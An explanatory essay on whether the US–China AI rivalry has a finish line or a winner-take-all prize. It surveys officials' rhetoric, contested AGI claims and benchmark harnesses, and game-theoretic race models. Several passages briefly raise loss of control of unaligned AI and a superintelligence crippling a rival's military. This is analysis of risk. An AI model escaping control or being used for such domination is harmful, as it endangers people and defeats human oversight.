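# Whether the US–China AI competition has a finish line or a winner-take-all prize

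## What it means to say that one country will win at AI

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI). They compete to build the most capable systems, to spread them through their own economies and armed forces, and to supply them to other countries. Politicians, executives and analysts, mostly American, often describe this competition as a race that one country will win, with lasting dominance as the prize. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), the importance of AI supremacy over China is one of the few things Donald Trump and Joe Biden agree on.

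### The vocabulary

A modern AI system is built around a model, a program that acquires its abilities by training on very large amounts of data. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, so the group changes every few releases. Training takes enormous computing power, or "compute", which comes from advanced chips in data centres. *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the competition with China by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes access to these chips as the most important ingredient of AI development. Companies also need the chips after training, to run the model for customers. American companies develop the best chips, and the US government limits their sale to China through export controls. American models lead Chinese ones by a few months, according to *Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI* (Tuquero, 2026), while the American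 lead in the quantity and quality of chips is much larger.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses a slightly higher standard, the level of the most competent humans. Such differences are one reason a few researchers say AGI has already arrived while others expect it to take decades. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above us as we are above frogs or field mice. They also explain that it could follow AGI quickly, because if AI systems can do the research that produces better AI systems, each generation may speed up the development of the next. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement,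 and it might lead to very fast progress, known as an intelligence explosion.

A lead can mean lead time, which is the number of months the follower needs to reach the leader's present capability, or the capability gap, which is how much better the leader's systems are at one moment. Suppose the follower is six months behind and capability doubles every six months. The leader's systems are then twice as good. If progress speeds up so that capability doubles every two months, and the follower stays six months behind, the leader's systems are eight times as good, because six months now contain three doublings. Nobody can measure AI capability this neatly, but people who agree on the lead time often disagree about the race because they have different views of how large a capability gap each month creates.

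### What the proponents have said

In its 2024 annual report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bomb during the Second World War, so the comparison implies a definite thing to build, a government to build it, and a rival to beat.

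The Trump administration made the race official policy on 23 July 2025, when it released "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan". According to the opening, as quoted by Asia Times, the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain "broad economic and military benefits". The White House wrote that America and its allies must win this race "just like we won the space race". In a statement at the front of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump calls it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning "non-negotiable" in the release *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025).

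Industry had been making a similar case. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* quotes Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, telling an audience that March that "whoever ends up winning ends up building the AI rails for the world". The metaphor suggests a commercial prize, with other countries running their business on the winner's systems.

The language grew starker in 2026, above all in the speeches of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who describes himself as one of the point people on the administration's AI policy. The Star-Telegram's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans* quotes his warning at a Washington event on 14 April that "if we don't win in AI, then it's game over". He put the United States three to six months ahead at the same event. The Miami Herald's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* attributes his confidence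 to a new Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. "You go from x to the 10th power to x to the 12th", he told the audience, "and then it's very difficult to catch up." Such a jump widens the gap in capability, but it lengthens the lead in time only if China cannot make the same jump a few months later.

In June, Bessent told the Economic Club of New York that AI's "biggest risk" was China getting ahead (Quaggin, 2026, *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest*). He went further on 8 September, saying that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this" and that nothing else, including the American defence budget, would matter if China pulled away in AI (The Straits Times, *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*).

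Four days later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay on slowing AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, but without giving up "the United States' lead in AI". In the passage on China, which Bauschard (2026) reproduces in *The Race to What?*, Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", because projects with ties to the Chinese Communist Party could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. He concludes that companies in democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead.

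Trump rejected the slowdown on 14 September, writing on Truth Social, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues cite from that day's *New York Times*. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power*, Trump was attacking Amodei by name when he wrote this, and boasted that the United States was "leading, by a lot, every other country". Amodei had asked for a slower pace, but he and Trump agreed that the United States must stay in front.

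Neither has changed his mind since. In a November 2026 sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposes legal speed limits on self-improving AI and talks with China on safety, but still insists that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The White House now uses "super intelligence", or SI, as a label for AI in general. Its undated page *Lead the World in SI* credits Trump with making the United States the world leader in SI, renames the 2025 plan "America's SI Action Plan", and advertises a Super Intelligence Challenge for schoolchildren. The White House is therefore not claiming that anyone has built superintelligence in the researchers' sense.

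Chinese officials talk less about winning than about stopping the United States from winning. WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that after Amodei's September essay, the Foreign Ministry complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and the Commerce Ministry accused the United States of seeking to monopolize the industry. Victor Gao, the vice-president of a Chinese think tank, who does not speak for the government, was blunter. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* reports that he said in a speech that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", and that it pursues AI leadership for that reason. A state that mainly wants to avoid being shut out can succeed without finishing first, and Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined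 to race to superintelligence.

### Five claims in one

Trump's four words use "wins" twice, and his argument depends on how the first sense leads to the second. Bauschard uses a term from competitive debating, "incomplete link chain", to criticize the argument that because China is authoritarian and might lead in AI, it could dominate democracies. The belief that one country will win at AI contains five claims, each of which can be false while others are true.

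1. The competition has an end point, an identifiable event that settles its outcome.
2. Being first brings a much larger reward than being second.
3. The reward lasts.
4. The winner can turn the reward into power over a rival that has nuclear weapons.
5. The reward belongs to the nation, and not merely to the company that built the winning system.

The proponents disagree most about whether there is an end point. The Commission named one, the acquisition of AGI. The White House named dominance, which has no end point because a country has to "maintain" it. Bessent's talk of the game being over suggests an end point, yet in June he also said that "we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead" (reprinted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), which is a task with no natural end. Anthropic rejects the idea of an end point, warning in its May 2026 paper that the word "race" can give "the false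 impression that there is a finish line". Critics such as Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* would agree on this point. Anthropic nevertheless wants the United States to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Its paper is also somewhat at odds with Amodei's later insistence on who builds AI "first", since being first requires a specific achievement to reach.

Anthropic's position is still coherent, because a competition can have very high stakes and no end point. The nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union is an example. Axios describes it as a decades-long stalemate that cost fortunes and more than once brought the world to the brink of catastrophe. No test or deployment settled it, but that does not mean the lead was unimportant or that either side could safely have stopped competing.

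A race can also have a clear finish line but no lasting prize. The space race was like this, which makes it an awkward precedent for the White House to use for AI. The United States put people on the Moon first, and both it and the Soviet Union then retreated from further human exploration of space for decades. A defender of the comparison can reply that a Moon landing mostly earned prestige, whereas advanced AI does useful work from its first day. That is a fair reply, but it rests on what the technology can do afterwards, not on who crossed the line first.

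The size of the reward is also separate from how long it lasts. A winner-take-all prize goes almost entirely to whoever is first, however narrow the margin, while a first-mover advantage is any benefit of being first and may fade within months. The Action Plan says the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set standards and gain "broad" benefits, but a country might have the largest ecosystem while coming second to every technical breakthrough. Lehane's rails could be profitable for whoever lays them and still leave room for a second network. Anthropic argues for a more durable advantage, in which more compute lets a company run more experiments and so discover better methods, and the advantage compounds as AI takes over more of the research.

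Bessent's remark about the defence budget goes beyond economics. The United States has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals in the world, so a Chinese lead in AI would make American defences irrelevant only if it made that arsenal irrelevant too. Likewise, an American victory would give Washington power over China only if it made China's nuclear weapons irrelevant. The drones in Amodei's example would not do this by themselves. Better drones might win a conventional war, but a country about to lose one could still threaten to use its nuclear weapons.

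The speakers pay the least attention to whether the reward belongs to the nation, perhaps because they take it for granted. Bessent celebrated Anthropic's new model as an American breakthrough, but the lead belonged to a private company, and part of the US government was trying not to use its products. That same spring, after the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a threat to the US supply chain, a court blocked a ban on government use of the company's products.

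Since the full claim needs all five parts, it is less probable than any one of them. Someone who gave the first part an 80 per cent chance, and each later part an 80 per cent chance if the earlier ones hold, should give the full claim about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). The later estimates have to be conditional because the parts are not independent. For example, an intelligence explosion that gave only one of the countries superintelligence would make an end point, a lasting reward and power over a nuclear-armed state all more likely. Estimating each part in isolation and multiplying the results would therefore underestimate the probability of the full claim.

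Not every policy depends on all five parts being true. Bessent's case against a pause requires only that falling behind would be very harmful. The case for racing at the expense of safety requires more, and its strength depends on which parts are true. If there is a finish line and the first across it takes nearly everything, then a one-day lead is as good as a one-year lead, and a leader who knew its lead exactly could use almost all of it for caution. If there is no finish line and the advantage simply grows with the gap, every month of delay does some harm, but no single month is decisive. Amodei's rule that democracies may slow down by as much as they are ahead is safest for a leader that can measure its lead well, and Bessent's estimate of the lead, three to six months, varies by a factor of two.

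## What could count as a finish line

An event must meet four conditions to be a finish line for the AI competition between the United States and China. It must be discrete, happening at a particular time rather than gradually. Both sides must be able to observe it, since otherwise neither would know when to stop. Both must be trying to reach it, because a country can't lose a race it isn't running. And it must settle the outcome, so that the loser can't later reverse the result. An event that meets only the first three conditions is one of any number of milestones a competition can have.

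The White House's favourite precedent, the Moon landing of July 1969, was a discrete and observable event. It happened on a known date, and hundreds of millions of people watched it on television. The United States and the Soviet Union were both trying to get there first, although the Soviet Union denied at the time that it was building a rocket to land its own cosmonauts. The landing settled which country would be first on the Moon, but the Cold War went on for another two decades.

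Whether the Moon landing was a finish line therefore depends on which competition we mean. Any contest has a finish line if we define it narrowly enough. For example, some company will be the first to get full marks on any given AI test. But politicians say that one country will win dominance, so a finish line for the AI race would have to settle which country dominates. Arbel and Tokson (2026), two American law professors, grant in their article for the website Lawfare, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, that the space race had a "clear flag-on-the-Moon moment", but argue that AI has none. They could have gone further, because even the Moon landing did not settle the larger rivalry between the US and the Soviet Union.

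### Reaching AGI

Whether a system is AGI depends on the definition, unlike whether an atomic bomb has exploded. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (roughly, "What would count as AGI really arriving?"), contrasts OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, with Google DeepMind's scale of five levels. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, mentions definitions based on economic effects, such as 100 billion dollars in profits or 10 per cent growth in world GDP. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests of general intelligence, asks whether a system can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system could meet this standard without meeting the economic ones, or the reverse.

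On 3 September 2026, OpenAI launched the model GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed the world to the AGI era. Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI had used Nvidia chips to train Astra. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man specified a definition of AGI or a test for it.

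The most striking evidence for their claim was Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. The player must discover the rules and the goal by acting, and humans can solve all the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent, each from a different harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. The lower score came from the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness, which produced the higher score, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed.

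Each score has some merit. People keep their train of thought between moves, so it seems unfair to take a model's away. OpenAI had made a similar complaint that July about its previous model's low scores, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). On the other hand, ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should solve the games under the Standard conditions, and only those conditions allow a fair comparison between companies. Scores under those conditions still rose from 7.8 per cent for the previous model to 62.7 per cent, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out.

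ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI on either score, so the choice of harness matters less to the question of AGI than it might seem. The games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most of life. When ARC Prize launched the test, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Astra did much worse on some tests that resemble ordinary work. By OpenAI's figures, it scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which involves business tasks across several applications.

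In his initial response, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, called the ARC result impressive but not proof of AGI. He said the key question was how robust the new abilities are, and described his verdict as very tentative. He was harsher about Huang, who he said had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports Marcus's estimate that Astra might meet one or two of ten criteria he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Marcus and Brundage consider meeting eight of them strong evidence of general intelligence.

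*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a blog post from the consultancy Forrester, accuses the critics of raising the standard for AGI, because several of the ten criteria look more like superintelligence. If that is right, a system could fail most of them and still be AGI. But Huang is a poor judge too. Fortune (2026) reports that Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, and he plainly does, because he sells the chips. There is no better judge, since no test of AGI is generally accepted.

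If Huang was right and AGI was the finish line, the United States would have won the race by the first week of September 2026. Neither government behaved as if it had. Two days after Huang's post, Bessent was still warning about what would happen if China won, and on the 14th Trump was still writing about whoever wins. They may simply have disbelieved Huang, so their behaviour does not prove that AGI cannot be a finish line, but competitors in a race can usually tell whether someone has finished without arguing about it.

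A rival would find this even harder to judge than the public would, because companies do not release everything they build. That same month, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow and credited it to an internal model more capable than Astra. A company could have AGI for months before anyone in Beijing or Washington could examine it.

It is also doubtful that both countries are heading for AGI. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), Kyle Chan describes China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", because it cares more about using AI throughout its economy. The more cautious *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI developers as it does Silicon Valley, and perhaps never will.

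CNAS assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is coming or already here, and divides the competition into four phases:

1. Both countries are pursuing AGI.
2. One country is on the cusp of it.
3. One country has it and the other does not.
4. Both countries have it.

CNAS thinks the competition would continue after one country had AGI, so AGI would not be a finish line. In its view, AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because the country would still need to find valuable tasks that AGI could do cost-effectively, and this might sometimes prove unworkable. CNAS even advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first, which suggests that getting it second would still be valuable.

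However, CNAS also warns that the phases "might blur together" if AGI's arrival is neither discrete nor observable. CNAS wants Washington to rehearse the decision to halt a Chinese AGI project, and the obvious time to step in is when China is on the cusp of AGI. But a government that cannot recognise that moment might act too late, or against a rival that was nowhere near AGI. The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a similar argument in her contribution to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). She says the danger comes largely from the long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, which makes miscalculation more likely. CNAS wants the government to track the inputs to AGI and key performance thresholds. That would help, but Astra's score on a single test changed by 37 percentage points depending on the harness, so even a well-chosen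 threshold may leave room for argument.

### Automated research and superintelligence

The full automation of AI research, when AI systems improve AI without human help, is more plausibly a discrete event. If people still do a tenth of the work, measured by the time it used to take, and AI systems do the rest instantly, research goes ten times as fast. If people do only a hundredth, it goes a hundred times as fast, and once they do none, human work no longer limits the speed at all. The final few per cent of automation could therefore speed up research more than all the automation before it. In practice, a shortage of chips for experiments would make the jump smaller and less sudden.

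Companies in both countries also have a reason to pursue automated research, whatever they think of AGI, because every developer wants faster, cheaper research. But outsiders would struggle to see it happen, because it would take place inside a company and ARC Prize is still exploring how to evaluate recursive self-improvement.

Automation would not necessarily settle the outcome either. Arbel and Tokson argue that self-improvement would produce a durable lead only if growth were exponential. They expect diminishing returns, probably because of limits on hardware, industrial capacity and electricity, and conclude that competitors would soon catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. This is plausible if returns diminish, because the leader would slow down while the follower was still progressing quickly. But if both grew exponentially at the same rate, the follower would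 never catch up.

Superintelligence is the possible finish line most likely to settle the competition. In a letter quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, describes the Silicon Valley view that an AI that passes a certain threshold might become superintelligent within weeks or hours. On this view, it might then cripple an adversary's military command or give its owner an insurmountable scientific lead. A change that took hours would be discrete enough to count as a finish line, but it might not be observable until the superintelligence did something. Third Way, a Washington think tank, writes that the singularity, a common name for the moment of runaway AI progress, "will not necessarily announce itself".

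Wang is sceptical because he thinks Chinese companies could probably follow closely. Unless the advantage was decisive immediately, the United States might lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb. Sam Roggeveen, who wrote the Lowy article, replies that being first with the bomb did matter in the Second World War, which would have turned out differently if Nazi Germany had built it first, but he finds it less clear that coming second mattered much in the Cold War. An invention can evidently settle one conflict without settling another. In 1945 the United States was already at war, and it used the bomb before any other country had one. By analogy, building superintelligence would not be enough to end the competition between the United States and China. The leader would also have to use it against its rival, or credibly threaten to.

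### The case against any finish line

Arbel and Tokson argue that the only way to win a military race in a lasting sense is to disable the rival permanently. The winner could conquer it, destroy its ability to do AI research and then monitor it indefinitely, or threaten annihilation so credibly that it submitted for good. Anything less would leave the loser free to keep working on AI. They acknowledge that policymakers may not have thought this far ahead, but say that those who do want a war of domination should admit it.

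They also argue that racing ahead can help the follower. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. The company said little about its methods, but competitors could see from the release that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model of its own. If the loser can see the winner cross a finish line, it also learns what is possible, so the crossing is less likely to settle the outcome unless the winner acts before the loser can copy the achievement.

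Much of this evidence is historical, and people who believe in a finish line usually think that superintelligence would be unlike any earlier weapon. Arbel and Tokson concede that its strategic advantages are "potentially enormous", but argue that it would be extraordinarily reckless to deploy a superintelligent system before we know how to align it (make it reliably pursue human goals). That is an excellent reason not to race for superintelligence, but it does not show that there is no finish line.

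Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, argues in Foreign Affairs that the competition has no single finish line because it consists of several contests. The two countries compete over frontier models, computing infrastructure, whose technologies and standards the rest of the world uses, and putting AI into physical systems such as robots and factories. A lead in one does not automatically carry over to the others. American companies control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 per cent, yet China could gain ground by selling cheaper models abroad and applying AI to its factories. Kahl expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", with each country ahead in different areas. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five separate races, including one to bring AI into national security organisations.

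This describes the current competition well, but it is less persuasive about a future in which one contest decides the others. A superintelligent system might design better chips, run factories and write software that every other country wanted to use, and the country that won the contest over frontier models could then win the rest. Kahl says only that an edge in one contest does not automatically carry over to the others. To rule out a finish line, he would have to show that no system could be good enough to make it carry over.

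### A line that is visible only in hindsight

People who believe in a finish line can accept most of these objections and give up the idea that crossing it must be a visible event. The line could be the point after which the loser can no longer recover, and a competition could pass that point without anyone noticing. A chess player can make the losing move long before checkmate, and both players may identify it only when they review the game. Similarly, the decisive event in AI might happen during an unremarkable week in a data centre, without anyone ever calling it AGI. Brockman makes a similar point about AGI itself in remarks quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, where he suggests that people looking back in a couple of years will date its creation to "about this time".

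This reply keeps only one condition, that the event must settle the outcome. That makes it more defensible, but this condition is the hardest to meet. Historians could agree with Brockman that AGI arrived in 2026 and still record that the two countries went on competing for the rest of the century. They might also disagree about the date. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher whom 吴 cites, expects AGI to blend so smoothly into existing growth that nobody will find the turning point even afterwards. Smooth progress could still pass a point of no return, as a canoe drifting steadily towards a waterfall does, but we should not expect to find that point by looking for a jump in test scores.

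Retrospective evidence of a finish line would have to show that the follower seriously tried to recover and failed because of the leader's advantage rather than the follower's own mistakes. A long lead would not be enough. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some countries have kept their leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique used to print the most advanced chips. Those leads are valuable, but they have not ended any great-power rivalry.

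Evidence that a point of no return is approaching would have to show that the leader's advantage is becoming harder to reverse. The leader's lead should grow as AI does more of the research, even when the follower spends more. Copying, buying and stealing should become less effective at closing the gap. There should also be a credible account of how the leader could turn its advantage into power over a nuclear-armed state. People who expect a point of no return should say in advance what would count against their view. If Chinese companies keep matching American breakthroughs within months, none of those breakthroughs was the point of no return, but without a test set in advance, believers can always reply that the next one will be.

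A finish line that governments cannot locate is also a poor guide to policy. It gives them a reason never to fall far behind, but they cannot justify a particular gamble this year by claiming that the line is near. The losing country would not know it had lost, so it would have no reason to stop competing.

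## What makes a prize winner-take-all

Even if the competition has no finish line, coming first could bring an enormous reward. The prize for coming first is the difference between what the leader gets and what the follower gets. Suppose AI is worth $1 trillion a year to the leader and $950 billion a year to the follower. Both countries should want AI very much, but coming first is worth only $50 billion a year. If the follower got nothing, coming first would be worth the full $1 trillion a year. It could be worth even more if the leader used its AI to coerce the follower, leaving the follower worse off than if nobody had built AI.

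Estimates of the total value of AI are therefore little help in measuring the prize. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, cites estimates as high as $17.1–25.6 trillion a year worldwide. Even if those figures are correct, the prize could still be tiny if AI spreads so quickly that the second country benefits about as much as the first.

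Whether it is worth taking risks to be first depends on how much more first place is worth than second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that moving faster raises a state's chance of being first from 50 to 70 per cent, but the extra danger loses it 5 units of value on average. If first place is worth 100 units more than second, moving faster gains the state 20 units (20 per cent of 100) and loses 5, so the risk is worth taking. If first place is worth only 10 units more, moving faster gains 2 units and loses 5, so the risk is not worth taking. The gain and loss are equal when the difference is 25 units.

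### Margin and duration

A prize can be large without depending much on how far ahead the winner is. In a patent race, someone who leads by a day can win everything. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876, and Bell got the patent. In most markets, a company that enters late can still win a share. Airbus delivered its first airliner about sixteen years after the Boeing 707 entered service, yet the two companies now share most of the world market for large jets.

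Economists can use one type of curve to represent both a shared prize and a winner-take-all one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI companies competing for a commercial prize, with each company's chance of winning depending on when it arrives. The contest sensitivity sets how much timing matters. For two competitors, a standard curve of this type gives the leader a share of 1/(1 + e^(−km)), where m is its lead in months and k is the sensitivity. If k is 0.1, the leader gets 52 per cent of the prize with a one-month lead and 77 per cent with a one-year lead. If k is 5, it gets 99 per cent with a one-month lead. The total prize is the same in both cases, but only the second is close to winner-take-all.

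Some researchers assume a winner-take-all prize in their models. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares how people and language models behave in an idealised AI race, where the company with more progress at the end wins a prize of 100, however small its lead. If the prize instead grows with the lead, secrecy becomes more valuable. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) makes this point about companies that keep their best models private. The longer a rival takes to notice, the larger the lead a company can build before the rival responds.

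A winner-take-all prize can also be temporary. Bell's patent lasted seventeen years, and then anyone could make telephones. In the illustrative example, suppose that being ahead is worth 50 units a year. The lead must then last more than six months, and so be worth more than 25 units, to justify the extra risk the state takes by moving faster. If the follower catches up in three months, the lead is worth only 12.5 units.

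In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model the reward as profits that two firms earn continuously. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's, and neither firm ever wins outright. They note that the model may also apply to the United States and China. It leaves open how long either side would stay ahead, which is the subject of a separate RAND model of the two economies.

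### RAND's model of the race to AGI

Abraham and colleagues imagine two countries that each choose how to develop AGI without knowing the other's choice. Each can follow a baseline strategy or an accelerated one, which is faster because it gives less priority to reducing risks. Exactly one country develops AGI first and receives a payoff A. The other receives B, mostly from adopting the technology once it exists. If both choose the same strategy, each has a 50 per cent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x.

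If either country accelerates, both incur a loss c from the added danger of catastrophe, including misuse, loss of control of the AI and war between great powers. They incur this loss even if the baseline country comes first.

The example fits this model if x is 30 per cent and c is 5. The table gives one country's expected payoff when first place is worth 100 and second place is worth either nothing or 90.

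| Country's choice | Rival's choice | First place worth 100 more | First place worth 10 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 50 | 95 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 65 | 92 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 25 | 88 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 45 | 90 |

When first place is worth 100 more, each country does better by accelerating, whether or not its rival does. Both therefore accelerate and get 45 each, although they would get 50 each if both stayed at baseline. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who each gain by betraying the other but would both be better off if neither did.

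When first place is worth only 10 more, each country does best to match its rival, staying at baseline if the rival does and accelerating if the rival accelerates. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Both countries prefer mutual restraint, but each must trust the other to choose it.

In general, the prisoner's dilemma arises when the extra chance of winning multiplied by the prize, (0.5 − x)(A − B), is greater than c, and the coordination game arises when it is less. Other games are possible, such as chicken, in which each country wants to do the opposite of its rival, but Abraham and colleagues consider the necessary assumptions generally unrealistic for AGI. They take more seriously the possibility that second place is better than first, because a follower can learn from the leader's efforts. In that case, by their formulas, neither country would gain by accelerating, whatever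 the other did.

The model assumes that a second accelerating country adds no further danger, which Abraham and colleagues list among its limitations. Under this assumption, once the rival has accelerated, accelerating is the best reply no matter how large c is, because the country bears c either way. In the right-hand column, accelerating in reply gains only 2 units, so if it added more than 2 units of danger, the country should stay at baseline even when the rival accelerates.

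Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, both countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress. If AGI is unlikely in any given round, these returns can outweigh the prize. Suppose first place is worth 100 units more and AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round. If both countries fix their strategies in advance, restraint is stable as long as it earns about 1.7 units more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance of AGI is 50 per cent, restraint has to earn 15 units more. But a country that moves faster will often have better products to sell in the meantime, so restraint may not earn more.

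Cooperation is easier if each country promises to stay at baseline until the other accelerates, and threatens to accelerate permanently after that. The countries can then keep holding back if AGI is unlikely enough in any one round and both earn more when both hold back than when both race. That second condition is more plausible, since racing can waste a great deal of money, but the threat works only if each country can detect the other's cheating.

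Abraham and colleagues conclude that if the United States and China both believe the benefits of being first outweigh the risks, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If both came to believe the risks were greater, they could cooperate, as countries have on nuclear arms control and biological weapons, provided they could verify each other's behaviour. This is sensible, but the report's preface goes further, suggesting that incentives will favour acceleration until countries build ways to coordinate. The algebra does not show this, because Abraham and colleagues never estimate A, B or c for the real world.

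They also assume that the risk does not depend on the prize. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the two are connected, because the assumptions that make superintelligence worth racing for also make the race dangerous. For instance, if superintelligence would give one side a decisive military advantage, a race to build it makes war between the great powers more likely. They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, much like RAND's coordination game. In the illustrative example, speed gains 20 per cent of the prize, so if the risk took away 30 per cent, speed would be a net loss however large the prize was.

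### Racing to the Precipice

RAND's model has a well-known predecessor in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which considers several teams trying to build the first AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, however small its lead. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding and otherwise causes a disaster.

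In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is called enmity. The prize for beating a rival that would otherwise succeed is therefore e. If e is 0, a team does not care who builds the AI, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that capability, like safety, varies between 0 and 1, and that no team knows its own capability or any other team's. By the paper's formulas, two teams with an enmity of 1 each choose a safety level of 0.5, so there is a 50 per cent chance of disaster. With five such teams, the chance is 80 per cent. If the two teams' enmity is 0.5, which halves the prize, they take full precautions and the chance is zero, although the technology is as powerful as before.

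If the two teams with an enmity of 1 know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader that sees a close rival behind it cuts its precautions. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. When the enmity is 1, its safety level equals its lead, which is very close to Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead. When the enmity is 0.5, its safety level can be twice its lead, because a follower with less to lose will take less risk to overtake it. Amodei's rule therefore suits a contest in which a rival's success is about as bad as a catastrophe.

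### Why these models cannot show that the prize exists

In all of these models, the size of the prize is an input. Armstrong and colleagues choose e, and Abraham and colleagues choose A and B. We can use the models to work out what rational countries would do if the prize were a certain size, but not whether it is that size.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the prospect of a global catastrophe would not stop a race to deploy AGI. Both countries would suffer the catastrophe whoever caused it, so it cancels out when a country compares going first with going second. This conclusion depends on Tan's assumption that the second country gets almost none of AGI's value. In his model, a country rushes to deploy AGI only if its value exceeds a threshold proportional to 1/(1 − 2S), where S is the second country's share. Compared with a share of zero,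 a share of a quarter doubles the threshold and a share of 40 per cent makes it five times as high. If the share is half, no value is high enough.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion with a prize that can vary from nothing to winner-take-all. It assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the prize is winner-take-all and technological uncertainty is low, its formulas imply that two evenly matched states can sustain a pause only if they think losing control of superintelligence would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning safely would be good. If coming second is worth 30 per cent of a win, that threshold falls to 0.8.

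Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes to a game between the United States and China, and finds that each makes the competition more dangerous. But Root assumes the wonder weapons, so this finding is not evidence that AI would produce them.

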